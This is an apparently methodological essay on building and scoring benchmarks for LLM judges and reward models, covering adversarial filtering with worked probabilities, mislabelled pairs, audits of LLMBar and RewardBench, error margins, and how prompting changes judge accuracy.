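Suppose that a builder has 1,000 candidates. On 900 easy ones, the filter model is right 70% of the time, and on 100 hard ones it is right 30% of the time. The builder collects eight votes on each pair and, as in LLMBar, keeps those with at most four right. If the votes are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance of keeping a pair is

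P(keep) = Σ C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight votes are right. This gives 19.4% for an easy pair and 94.2% for a hard one. About 175 easy pairs and 94 hard ones survive, or 27% of the candidates.

The filter leaves the builder 269 pairs to read instead of 1,000 and removes only six hard ones. But only 35% of the remaining pairs are hard, so surviving the filter doesn't prove that a pair is difficult. The rest are easy pairs on which the filter model happened to do badly, and they outnumber the hard ones because there were nine times as many to begin with.

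Real votes are not independent. Four prompts for the same model tend to produce the same mistakes, and a judge often gives the same verdict in both orders. The table keeps the 70% and 30% but changes how the votes are related.

| Relation between the eight votes | Easy pairs kept | Hard pairs kept | Candidates kept | Hard pairs among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 19.4% | 94.2% | 27% | 35% |
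| Each judge votes the same way in both orders | 34.8% | 91.6% | 41% | 23% |
| The four judges always agree, but the two orders are independent | 51.0% | 91.0% | 55% | 17% |
| All eight votes always agree | 30.0% | 70.0% | 34% | 21% |

Correlated votes make the filter much weaker, because eight votes that repeat one another carry only as much information as one, two or four independent votes. The third row is the worst because ties are common and every tie keeps a pair. That row also describes OffsetBias's rule, if its two filter models make independent mistakes. A builder limited to eight votes will usually get a stronger filter from eight different models than from one model with several prompts.

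### Why the filter model scores low

No pair that survived LLMBar's filter had more than four correct votes out of eight, so the four ChatGPT judges' combined accuracy on these pairs was at most 50% before the builders corrected any labels or ran any test. A score below chance normally suggests that the distractors attract a judge, but for a model used in the filter, it may only reflect the rule for keeping pairs.

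How much of this carries over to the final test depends on how consistently the filter model repeats its verdicts. The next table continues the example and adds an unrelated judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

| Pairs | Filter model's accuracy | Unrelated judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 66% | 66% |
| Survivors, if the filter model's votes are independent | 56% | 56% |
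| Survivors, if the filter model always repeats its verdict | 0% | 62% |

In the second row, both judges do worse only because a larger share of the remaining pairs are hard. In the last row, two equally good judges end up 62 points apart. Zeng and colleagues ran their judges with the randomness turned off, which brings ChatGPT's case closer to the last row, although different prompts will change some verdicts. They acknowledge that the filtering made the set harder for ChatGPT. The filtering probably doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's low scores, since LLaMA-2, which wasn't used to filter the pairs, scored about as low with the same plain prompt.

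Filtering also lowers the scores of related models if they make the same mistakes as the filter model. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made three filtered versions, each based on a different model's embeddings, and trained and tested models on each version.

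| Model used for filtering | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older system | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on the set BERT filtered, but by only 5.6 on the set RoBERTa filtered. The formula for a writer's advantage also applies to filters and gives (61.8 − 57.0) − (71.4 − 62.6) = −4.0 points. Each model did worse on its own filtered set than the general difficulty of the two sets can explain. Having less training data explains little of the drop in accuracy, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample the same size as its own filtered set.

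A filter model can still score highest if it is much better than the others. BERT-Large did the filtering for HellaSwag and still had the best score, 47.3% against 41.7% for the next model, which surprised Zellers and colleagues. BERT had been far ahead of older systems on SWAG, and the human checks after filtering had replaced some of the endings that fooled it. Its lead on HellaSwag may still not be a fair measure of how much better it was.

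### What happened with 18 filter models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of the problem. The researchers used 18 language models of widely varying strength, one at a time, to filter four existing datasets. Two, SNLI and MNLI, are about how two sentences relate. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

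They adapted AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training examples and then removed easy questions from a separate test set. Filtering therefore changed the test set without affecting what the tested models had learned. They also averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs to reduce the effect of chance in any single run.

Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all the models tested. On the original MNLI questions, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the strongest model was the filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give 33%.

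The models' ranking also changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing. All the scores were between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. The common-sense datasets give some support to the second explanation, because scores there stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

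Every filter model except the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places on sets that it had filtered itself, and none rose. Noise alone does not explain this, because it should have moved some models in the middle of the ranking up.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to defeat a chosen model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most other models scored at chance on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the models they tested had served as targets.

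These were models from 2021 that classified sentences or chose among fixed options, so the effects may differ in size for judges. The same cause should still apply, because it only requires a model to repeat some of the mistakes the builder used to select the questions.

### Wrong labels survive too

A filter keeps the pairs on which its model disagrees with the label. A good judge will disagree with a wrong label, so wrongly labelled pairs pass the filter more often than correctly labelled ones. LLMBar's cube pair, for example, passed with a wrong answer marked as the better one.

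In the running example, suppose that 45 of the 900 easy pairs have the wrong label. The filter model picks the truly better answer 70% of the time, so it agrees with these labels only 30% of the time. The filter therefore treats these pairs like hard ones, and 94.2% of them survive. Mislabeled pairs make up 4.5% of the candidates but 14% of the survivors.

A better filter model makes this worse. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on every pair, and 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. With eight independent votes, only about five of the 950 correctly labelled pairs pass the filter, along with nearly all of the mislabelled ones. About nine-tenths of the "difficult" set would be mislabelled.

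Phang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI question, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the whole test set. It was about 91% on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round, but only 73.2% on those that remained after filtering with the strongest model. Some of the remaining questions may have been difficult or open to more than one reading, and Phang and colleagues could not tell how many were mislabelled. Le Bras and colleagues' SNLI results also fit the pattern, with people's accuracy falling from 88.1% to 77.8%.

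Anyone who filters candidate pairs therefore has to check the remaining pairs by hand, because a random check before filtering will greatly underestimate the share of wrong labels in the finished test.

### Remedies and their costs

A builder can use several filter models from unrelated families. If five models vote and the builder keeps only the pairs that at least three misjudge, one model's peculiar mistakes can't keep a pair in the set. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks use such panels. The extra runs cost money, and Phang and colleagues point out that a panel would not solve the problem of disputed labels, since all their filter models selected for those. With a panel, filtering also affects the scores of more models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* calls testing models on items chosen with their own outputs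 a form of circular analysis.

Leaving the filter models out of the ranking avoids that circularity. JudgeBench-Pro's published comparison does this, since Qwen3-32B chose the pairs but is not among the five judges. But readers then learn nothing about the excluded models, which may be the ones they use. It is also hard to decide which related models to exclude. A new version of the filter model is an obvious one, but another company's model may have been trained on the filter model's answers.

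Builders can check whether filtering biases results for models related to the filter models by comparing them with unrelated models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families that helped filter it with three models that had no part in its construction. The comparison is meant to check whether filtering might have given the first group an advantage, but it could also reveal a disadvantage. Average scores alone are weak evidence of either, because one group may simply be better. Comparing how far each model's accuracy falls between the unfiltered candidates and the finished set is more informative.

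That requires the unfiltered set, which builders should publish. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the roughly 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed from WinoGrande, though mainly as extra training data. The LLMBar paper doesn't report how many candidates the filter dropped, so readers can't work out how much of the difficulty comes from selection. The main extra work in publishing every candidate is checking labels, and in the running example the builder would have to check nearly four times as many pairs. A random sample of 200 unfiltered pairs would be a reasonable compromise, since it is enough to measure a judge's accuracy to within about seven percentage points.

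Filtered sets also become easier as models improve. When WinoGrande was released, the best model scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a later score of 87.5% for GPT-4, near the human score of 94%. Zellers and colleagues argue that builders should make new versions with the latest models as filters. When they filtered with a smaller version of BERT, the stronger BERT-Large scored 63% on a part of HellaSwag that people had not checked. Refiltering makes the test hard again, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. It also puts the newest models at a disadvantage, and because these models are better judges, a larger share of the remaining pairs have wrong labels.

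For misleading pairs, SWAG's original approach may be a better choice than any of these. The builder can keep the pairs in which a classifier given only length, formatting and word choice prefers the distractor. This selects directly for worse answers that look better, without relying on any judge's mistakes, so it should collect fewer wrong labels. Many of the remaining pairs will be easy for a judge that reads carefully, so the set has to be larger to separate strong judges. If it is still too easy, the builder can drop the pairs that every model in a mixed panel gets right. This removes the least useful pairs without requiring any particular model to fail.

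## Checking that the preferred answer is really better

Filtering raises the share of wrong labels, so a builder has to check the pairs that remain. A label can be wrong because the weaker model made a mistake, as LLaMA-7B did with the cube. The distractor may also answer the original instruction, or the instruction may be so loose that both answers are acceptable.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a pair from LLMBar's Neighbor subset in which the distractor answers the original instruction. A user asks why their 3D prints keep detaching from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The preferred answer suggests that the surface may not be smooth enough and recommends a smooth one. The distractor, apparently written for a question about warping, recommends glue, a warmer print bed and slower printing. Warping and detachment have overlapping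 causes, so the distractor's advice would help the user more.

In one GPTInst pair, the instruction is to write a creative slogan for a typical environmental charity. The preferred answer is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the distractor is a more poetic slogan about wildlife conservation. The first may be labelled better because the instruction includes the word "typical", but most readers would accept either slogan.

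### Repairing a pair

When a label is wrong or unclear, the builder can change the label, an answer or the instruction, or drop the pair. In one pair from AlpacaFarm, the instruction was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The answer labelled as better was "The snow was covered with trees", and the other was "The trees were not covered with snow". But "invert" can mean negating a sentence, exchanging its nouns or changing its word order, so which answer is better depends on the meaning chosen. Zeng and colleagues changed both the instruction and an answer.

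The new instruction asks for "a syntactic inversion", which changes the word order but keeps the meaning. The rewording made both answers wrong, so the researchers replaced the second with "Covered with snow were the trees", which made the label clear. The pair belongs to LLMBar's natural subset, even though the researchers reworded its instruction and wrote its preferred answer. Repairs like this make a set less representative of ordinary data, so a builder should record them.

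Some pairs aren't worth repairing. Zeng and colleagues dropped one in which a user asks for help hacking into someone's Facebook account and both answers refuse in nearly the same words.

### Ways of checking

Reading every pair, as Zeng and colleagues did, is the most thorough check and the slowest. At five minutes a pair, LLMBar's 419 pairs would take one person about 35 hours. Readers can still miss errors, especially if they know how the builder made the pair. Someone who knows a distractor was written for another question may assume it fails the original one, which could explain why the 3D printing pair wasn't removed. Hiding the labels and shuffling the answers helps. For their 80 hand-made test cases, Park and colleagues kept editing until every author agreed that one answer was objectively better.

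Park and colleagues asked a model whether the two instructions mean the same thing, which takes only one short call per pair. But this check would have passed the 3D printing pair, because a question about warping differs from one about detachment. It also doesn't cover the preferred answer, so it would not have caught the cube error.

Another option is to require two models to agree. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers as accurate or inaccurate and grouped them into sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. They dropped every set on which the models disagreed, about 30% of the total, which probably removed many of the hardest questions.

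Keeping only the pairs on which two models agree doesn't remove the pairs that both label wrongly. Suppose each model is wrong on 18% of pairs and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 30% of pairs (2 × 0.18 × 0.82), which are dropped. Both are wrong on about 3% (0.18²), which is almost 5% of the pairs that remain. Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher.

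Programs can check explicit constraints consistently and with little effort, but they check nothing else. For Precise Instruction Following, Malik and colleagues left out constraints that made no sense for a prompt or badly damaged the answers, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also read each item to make sure that meeting the constraint had not spoiled the answer. Land and Bikel still found an item that required the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence, but the preferred answer had it in the fifth note of a list. The program may have counted sentences differently.

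A program that compares results with an answer key repeats the key's mistakes. One JudgeBench question is about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it lands. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the key that JudgeBench inherited has 198.7. Both answers in the pair are wrong, and the preferred one matches the key.

The easiest option is to check the method on some examples and trust it for the rest, as Malik and colleagues did for Focus. This works if the method fails rarely and in predictable ways, but it misses failures that depend on the particular prompt, such as when the answer to a neighbour instruction also suits the original instruction.

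### What human agreement shows

The co-authors who tested LLMBar's labels agreed on 94% of the 80 sampled pairs, or 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones. For a proportion p from n pairs, a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 98% for 57 of 60 and 70% to 97% for 18 of 20. The second interval is wide, so the sample is too small to show whether people agree less on the natural pairs.

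These figures measure how often two readers agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the label, so two readers who both reject a label count as agreeing. If each reader is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. Agreement of 95% then means that each reader is right about 97% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time would therefore be slightly worse than one of these readers.

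Zeng and colleagues asked the co-authors which answer better followed the instruction. Their agreement suggests that experts who share a definition can apply it consistently. It doesn't show that ordinary users would make the same choices, especially if asked which answer they would rather receive. For example, a user whose 3D prints keep coming loose would probably choose the advice about glue.

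### How label errors limit scores

Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. The judge gets credit when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5%. The next table keeps e at 5% and also shows how many of the judge's recorded mistakes are really correct verdicts on mislabelled pairs.

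| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Recorded mistakes that are really correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

Label errors hardly matter when a judge is weak, but once it scores above 90%, they can account for most of its recorded mistakes. A developer who tries to correct those mistakes may then make the judge worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top reward models already score above 95% on RewardBench and argues that the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them, partly because GPT-4 decided some of the labels.

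A perfect judge would score 1 − e, or 95% in this example. A judge that scores 98% must therefore agree with some of the wrong labels, perhaps because they were in its training data.

### What audits have found

Land and Bikel audited RewardBench (which includes LLMBar's pairs), RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, along with three multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran 114 models on the items and looked at which models agreed with each label. If a label is right, abler models should agree with it more often. They fitted a curve to each item:

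P(agree) = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. The weakest models agree with the label at rate c and the strongest at rate d. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged an item if the curve with d = 0 fitted better, meaning that agreement with the label falls as ability rises.

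This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or about 5%. After reading other models' arguments for each side, GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves. The table below gives the share of strongly flagged items in several sets.

| Set | How the builders checked it | Strongly flagged |
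|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Read every pair | 4.0–6.7%, depending on the subset |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Required two models to agree | 5.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | Checked the method | 5.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | Ran a program, then read every item | 7.1% |
| RM-Bench, chat | Checked the answers by hand | 15.6% |

LLMBar's labels don't look clearly better than those of Focus, although LLMBar's builders did far more reading. But the comparison is unfair to LLMBar, because its adversarial filter would have raised the share of wrong labels before anyone read the pairs.

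Many of RM-Bench's flaws come from shortening the preferred answer. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The short version of the preferred answer only restates the task in one sentence, while the distractor contains working code. With the looser threshold, Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the Hard chat comparisons, so judges' low scores on Hard chat partly reflect bad labels. Anyone who writes plain versions of correct answers should check that they still answer the question.

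Focus may also have more wrong labels than judges' high scores suggest. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that chose the labelled answer on 98.4% of Focus's prompts, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them, but could not examine the data. Several other judges scored above 96% on Focus, so the evidence for Focus's labels doesn't come from this model alone.

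A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The same pattern can appear when weak models guess at random and strong ones all make the same plausible mistake. This is a particular concern with misleading pairs, because their distractors are meant to be plausible. Simpler flags can be much less reliable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Of the 998 flagged questions in its checked set, the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%.

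The number of errors found also depends on who reviews the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong labels, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The counts differed mainly because some models were stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

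Modest label noise may not change which judge comes first. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test pairs of longer conversations, found that mislabelled and ambiguous pairs were concentrated among the hardest. It drops the hardest pairs, but keeping them barely changes the ranking of judges (rank correlation of at least 0.997). In a set of misleading pairs, the hardest ones also include the most effective distractors, so it would be better to read them than to drop them.

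### What counts as better

Careful readers can still disagree about what makes an answer better. In the cube pair, a student might prefer the formula to the number because the formula works for any cube. LLMBar's only criterion is instruction following, and by that criterion the number is better because the user asked for the area of a particular cube.

Marking a judge wrong for choosing the formula is fair only if the judge knows the criterion. In their plain prompt, Zeng and colleagues ask for the best output for the instruction, so a judge could reasonably take the student's side. In another version, they add rules to put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and detail, and not to favour extra material. With these rules, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor and from 76.6% to 86.4% on GPTInst. Some of its earlier mistakes may have come from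 using a different standard, although the rules may also have made it read more carefully. ChatGPT's average on the adversarial subsets fell from 32.0% to 30.6%, so stating the criterion was not enough for a weaker judge.

A criterion also has to specify how to judge an answer that is relevant but inaccurate. One Focus prompt is a question about whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The preferred answer stays on brain scans but contains some medical errors, while a distractor is accurate but drifts to scans of other organs. Land and Bikel consider either choice defensible, depending on whether relevance or accuracy comes first.

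Most reward models can't be given a criterion to judge by, so it is safer to test them on pairs that two groups of readers have checked. One group says which answer follows the instruction, the other says which answer they would rather receive, and the builder keeps only the pairs on which both groups choose the preferred answer. This will remove some good pairs, perhaps including the cube pair, but a reward model's mistakes on the rest will be much harder to explain as a difference in standards.

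## Running the judge and reading its score

LLMBar's plain prompt doesn't allow ties, so a judge that compares each pair in both orders picks a winner twice for each pair. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect its scores and one run is enough.

### Combining accuracy and agreement

Each pair can end in one of three ways. Let c be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, w the share it gets wrong in both, and d the share on which its two verdicts differ. A split pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so

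accuracy = c + d/2

positional agreement = c + w

The three shares add up to 1, so a reader can calculate them from the published accuracy and agreement: d = 1 − agreement, c = accuracy − d/2, and w = 1 − accuracy − d/2. The table shows the shares for two judges that Zeng and colleagues ran on the 134 Neighbor pairs with a plain prompt, and for three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Split |
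|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 89.6% | 59.0% | 30.6% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT | 17.9% | 73.1% | 4.5% | 68.7% | 26.9% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sees through half of the distractors and falls for the rest | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-4's 89.6% agreement between the two orders includes 41 pairs on which it chose the distractor both times. Those pairs account for 30.6 of the 35.8 points it lost, and split pairs account for the other 5.2. Showing the answers in both orders offsets a preference for the first or second position, but not a preference for the distractor.

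ChatGPT was right in both orders on 6 pairs and wrong in both on 92. A judge that guessed would get about as many of each, and coin flips would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10²⁰ attempts. ChatGPT's accuracy was 17.9%, and reversing all its verdicts would raise it to 82.1%, so it told the two answers apart quite reliably but preferred the distractors. The builders had used ChatGPT to filter the pairs, which exaggerates this preference. The preference could come from polish, length, familiar content or a different idea of what "better" means, and the score doesn't show which.

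Some split verdicts are due to chance rather than position. Most models generate text partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair in the same order. A builder can measure how often this happens by running the judge twice on each pair without swapping the answers. If the verdict changes on 8% of pairs, a split rate of 10% after swapping is little evidence of position bias.

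### Margins of error

The 134 Neighbor pairs stand in for all the similar pairs that a builder could have made, so a judge's score on them is an estimate. The judge earns 1 point for a pair it gets right in both orders, half a point for a split and 0 otherwise. With accuracy A on n pairs, the standard error and the 95% interval are

SE = √([A(1 − A) − d/4] / n)

A ± 1.96 × SE

This is the usual standard error of an average, worked out for scores of 0, ½ and 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every score. For GPT-4 on Neighbor it gives 64.2% ± 7.6 points. On GPTOut, which has only 47 pairs, GPT-4's accuracy was 76.6% and its agreement 87.2%, so the margin is ± 11.0 points. GPT-4 scored 12.4 points higher on GPTOut than on Neighbor, but the margin on that difference is ± 13.4 points, so GPTOut may not be easier for it.

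These margins are slightly too narrow for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a judge gets everything right, because it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. GPT-4 scored 36 points out of 47 on GPTOut, which gives a Wilson interval of 63% to 86%. That is a little wider than necessary, because the Wilson formula assumes that every pair is either right or wrong.

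Setting a model's randomness to zero, as Zeng and colleagues did, makes results easier to reproduce. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the model's behaviour and even increase the variation between questions. The alternative is to run each question several times and average the results. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't make up for a shortage of pairs; in the same example, no number of runs would cut the variance by more than two-thirds.

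### Swapped copies are not new pairs

Running both orders gives 268 verdicts on Neighbor, but they are not independent. A judge that picks the distractor in one order usually picks it in the other, so the second verdict adds little information. GPT-4's 268 verdicts carry about as much information as 151 independent ones. Using 268 as the sample size would understate its margin of error, giving 5.7 points instead of 7.6.

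Miller's general remedy is to treat related questions as a cluster and correct the standard error for the similarity within each cluster. On a mathematics test that asks each question in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one. Here the ratio can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, because each cluster contains only the two verdicts on one pair. The formula above already includes this correction, because it scores each pair once. Restyled versions of the same question, as in JudgeBench-Pro, need a further correction, with the question as the cluster. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), does these calculations.

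Park and colleagues may have counted swapped copies as separate cases in their significance tests. Their benchmark, EvalBiasBench, has 80 hand-made cases, which they report as 160 after swapping. They test whether their judge differs significantly from the others, and whether each judge differs from guessing. These tests probably used the doubled counts, because the paper prints those counts beside the results and mentions no correction.

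However, they write that only GPT-4o did significantly better than their judge on "nested instructions", cases in which the text to be processed contains a request of its own. Their own reward model scored 83.3% on these cases, and their judge scored 50.0%. That difference is significant if each score comes from 24 verdicts (z = 2.45, above the 1.96 threshold) but not if each comes from 12 cases (z = 1.73). So they either used the smaller count or left their reward model out of the comparison.

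The choice of count affects whether some of the results are significant. Over the whole benchmark, their judge scored 85.0% and Llama 3 70B scored 75.0%. With a count of 160 for each judge, z is 2.24, which is significant at the 5% level. With 80, z is 1.58, which is not. Their judge's lead over GPT-3.5, which scored 45.0%, is significant with either count.

A two-proportion test also ignores the fact that both judges saw the same cases. Miller recommends comparing judges pair by pair, since judges tend to find the same pairs hard. If r is the correlation between their scores on individual pairs, the standard error of the difference is

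√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Explicit rules raised GPT-4's score on Neighbor by 14.5 points. The margin of error on that gain would be 10.1 points if the two runs had used unrelated pairs, but 7.2 points if their results on the same pairs had a correlation of 0.5. The published averages don't include this correlation, so builders should release the verdict on every pair.

### Two kinds of average

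Zeng and colleagues average the scores of the subsets, giving each subset equal weight, so one of the 46 Manual pairs counts almost three times as much as one of the 134 Neighbor pairs. Their best prompt raised GPT-4's average on the adversarial subsets from 73.1% to 82.8%, a gain of 9.7 points. The gain is larger when each pair has equal weight, at 13.3 points (from 71.2% to 84.5%), because the prompt helped most on the largest subset and lowered the score somewhat on GPTOut.

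Park and colleagues report both kinds of average for their judge's accuracy on LLMBar. It is 76.3% in one table, which averages over the four adversarial subsets, and 81.4% in another, which averages over all the pairs, including the easier natural ones. The 81.4% is therefore not comparable with GPT-4's 82.8%.

An average over all pairs gives larger subsets more weight, while an average of the subset scores keeps the largest subset from dominating. Neither is right in general, so reporting each subset's score separately is safest.

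### One right answer in four

Most of RewardBench 2 uses the same format as Focus, with three wrong answers to each right one and a chance level of 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format so that good judges could score further above chance. A reward model scores all four answers and succeeds if it gives the right one the highest score. A prompted judge either picks the best of the four or rates each one separately. Malik and colleagues tried both methods with each judge and report the better result, which slightly inflates prompted judges' scores.

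A score of 40% would be below chance on LLMBar but is well above it here. To put the two formats on one scale, subtract the chance level and divide by the room above it:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, 55% on questions with four answers is equivalent to 70% on pairs, since each score is 40% of the way from guessing to perfect. The measure corrects for guessing, but not for the added difficulty of having three wrong answers to avoid instead of one.

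The format also changes what a low score means. One very attractive distractor is enough to make a judge fail, even if the judge would reject the other two, so a builder should record which wrong answer it chose. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but a builder can control for position in four runs by rotating the answers so that each appears once in each place.

RewardBench 2's overall score is an unweighted average over six parts of 102 to 495 prompts each. The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1% by that method and would score 88.7% if every prompt counted equally. In one part, Ties, each question has several right answers. The Ties score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. It therefore isn't a plain accuracy, and the 25% chance level doesn't apply.

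### How the prompt changes the score

Zeng and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting GPT-4. All except the plain prompt included their rules, which put precise execution of the instruction first. The table shows results for seven of the nine, averaged over the adversarial subsets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Agreement | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
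| Plain | 73.1% | 89.0% | 21.4% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 91.0% | 14.7% |
| Rules, explanation before the verdict | 76.6% | 87.6% | 17.2% |
| Rules, discussion among several copies of GPT-4 | 78.9% | 83.0% | 12.6% |
| Rules, explanations in both orders, then a final decision | 80.3% | 96.8% | 18.1% |
| Rules, reference answer | 82.6% | 88.0% | 11.4% |
| Rules, own criteria and reference answer | 82.8% | 88.2% | 11.3% |

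In the last method, GPT-4 first lists what a good answer to the particular instruction needs and writes its own answer, then uses the list and that answer to compare the pair. But the rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained, and they need no additional calls to the model. The remaining 2 points could be chance on a set of this size.

The fifth method raises agreement by almost 6 points over the rules alone without raising accuracy. GPT-4 settled most of its split pairs, but slightly more of them wrongly than rightly, and the share it got wrong in both orders grew. Some of the high agreement also comes from the method's design, because GPT-4 has already considered both orders whenever its first two verdicts conflict. A developer who chose a judge by agreement would pick this prompt over the last one, although the last one is wrong in both orders much less often.

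Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with using the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations often favoured the answer with better surface quality even more strongly. The drop is close to the margin of error, but Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in other judges. In *The Comparative Trap*, they ran six models on the adversarial pairs. Explaining first lowered the accuracy of four models and raised that of the other two by less than 2 points each.

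### Scoring answers one at a time

Jeong and colleagues suspected that comparing the two answers directly was part of the problem. An interviewer choosing between two candidates may be swayed by the more fluent speaker, but might notice that person's weaker technical answers when assessing each candidate alone. So they had each judge rate the two answers separately and counted the higher-rated answer as the judge's choice.

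They also tested a combination called PrePair, in which the judge first assesses each answer in writing without seeing the other, then reads both assessments and picks a winner. This takes three calls to the model instead of one, although a builder who compares many answers can reuse the assessments.

| Judge | Rates each answer alone | Compares the pair | Explains, then compares | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
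| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |

Every judge in the table did better when it rated each answer on its own than when it compared two answers, but the advantage was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 2 for GPT-4o. With PrePair, GPT-4o got just one more of the 319 comparisons right. PrePair's headline improvement of 24.48% is an average of relative gains across six models. The average gain is 11.1 percentage points, and most of it comes from weak judges.

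The improvement seems to come from assessing the answers separately. As a control, Jeong and colleagues had the judges write the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 37.6%, hardly better than with a plain comparison.

Every score Jeong and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of pairs, which suggests that they counted one verdict per pair and did not average over both orders of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scores 48.6% on plain comparison in the main results but 61.4% in the 2024 version's breakdown by subset. If the second figure is correct, the model does not gain from rating each answer separately, as it appears to in the main results.

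They also read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict, and 64 correctly described the distractor's weakness, so the judges had often identified the fault but given it too little weight. Their published example is less convincing. The task is to write a witty headline that summarises an article about spinach increasing intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" over a headline that asks whether spinach is a brain food or just another leafy green. The question is labelled as the better headline, but the judge's choice states the finding and has a pun, and many editors would prefer it.

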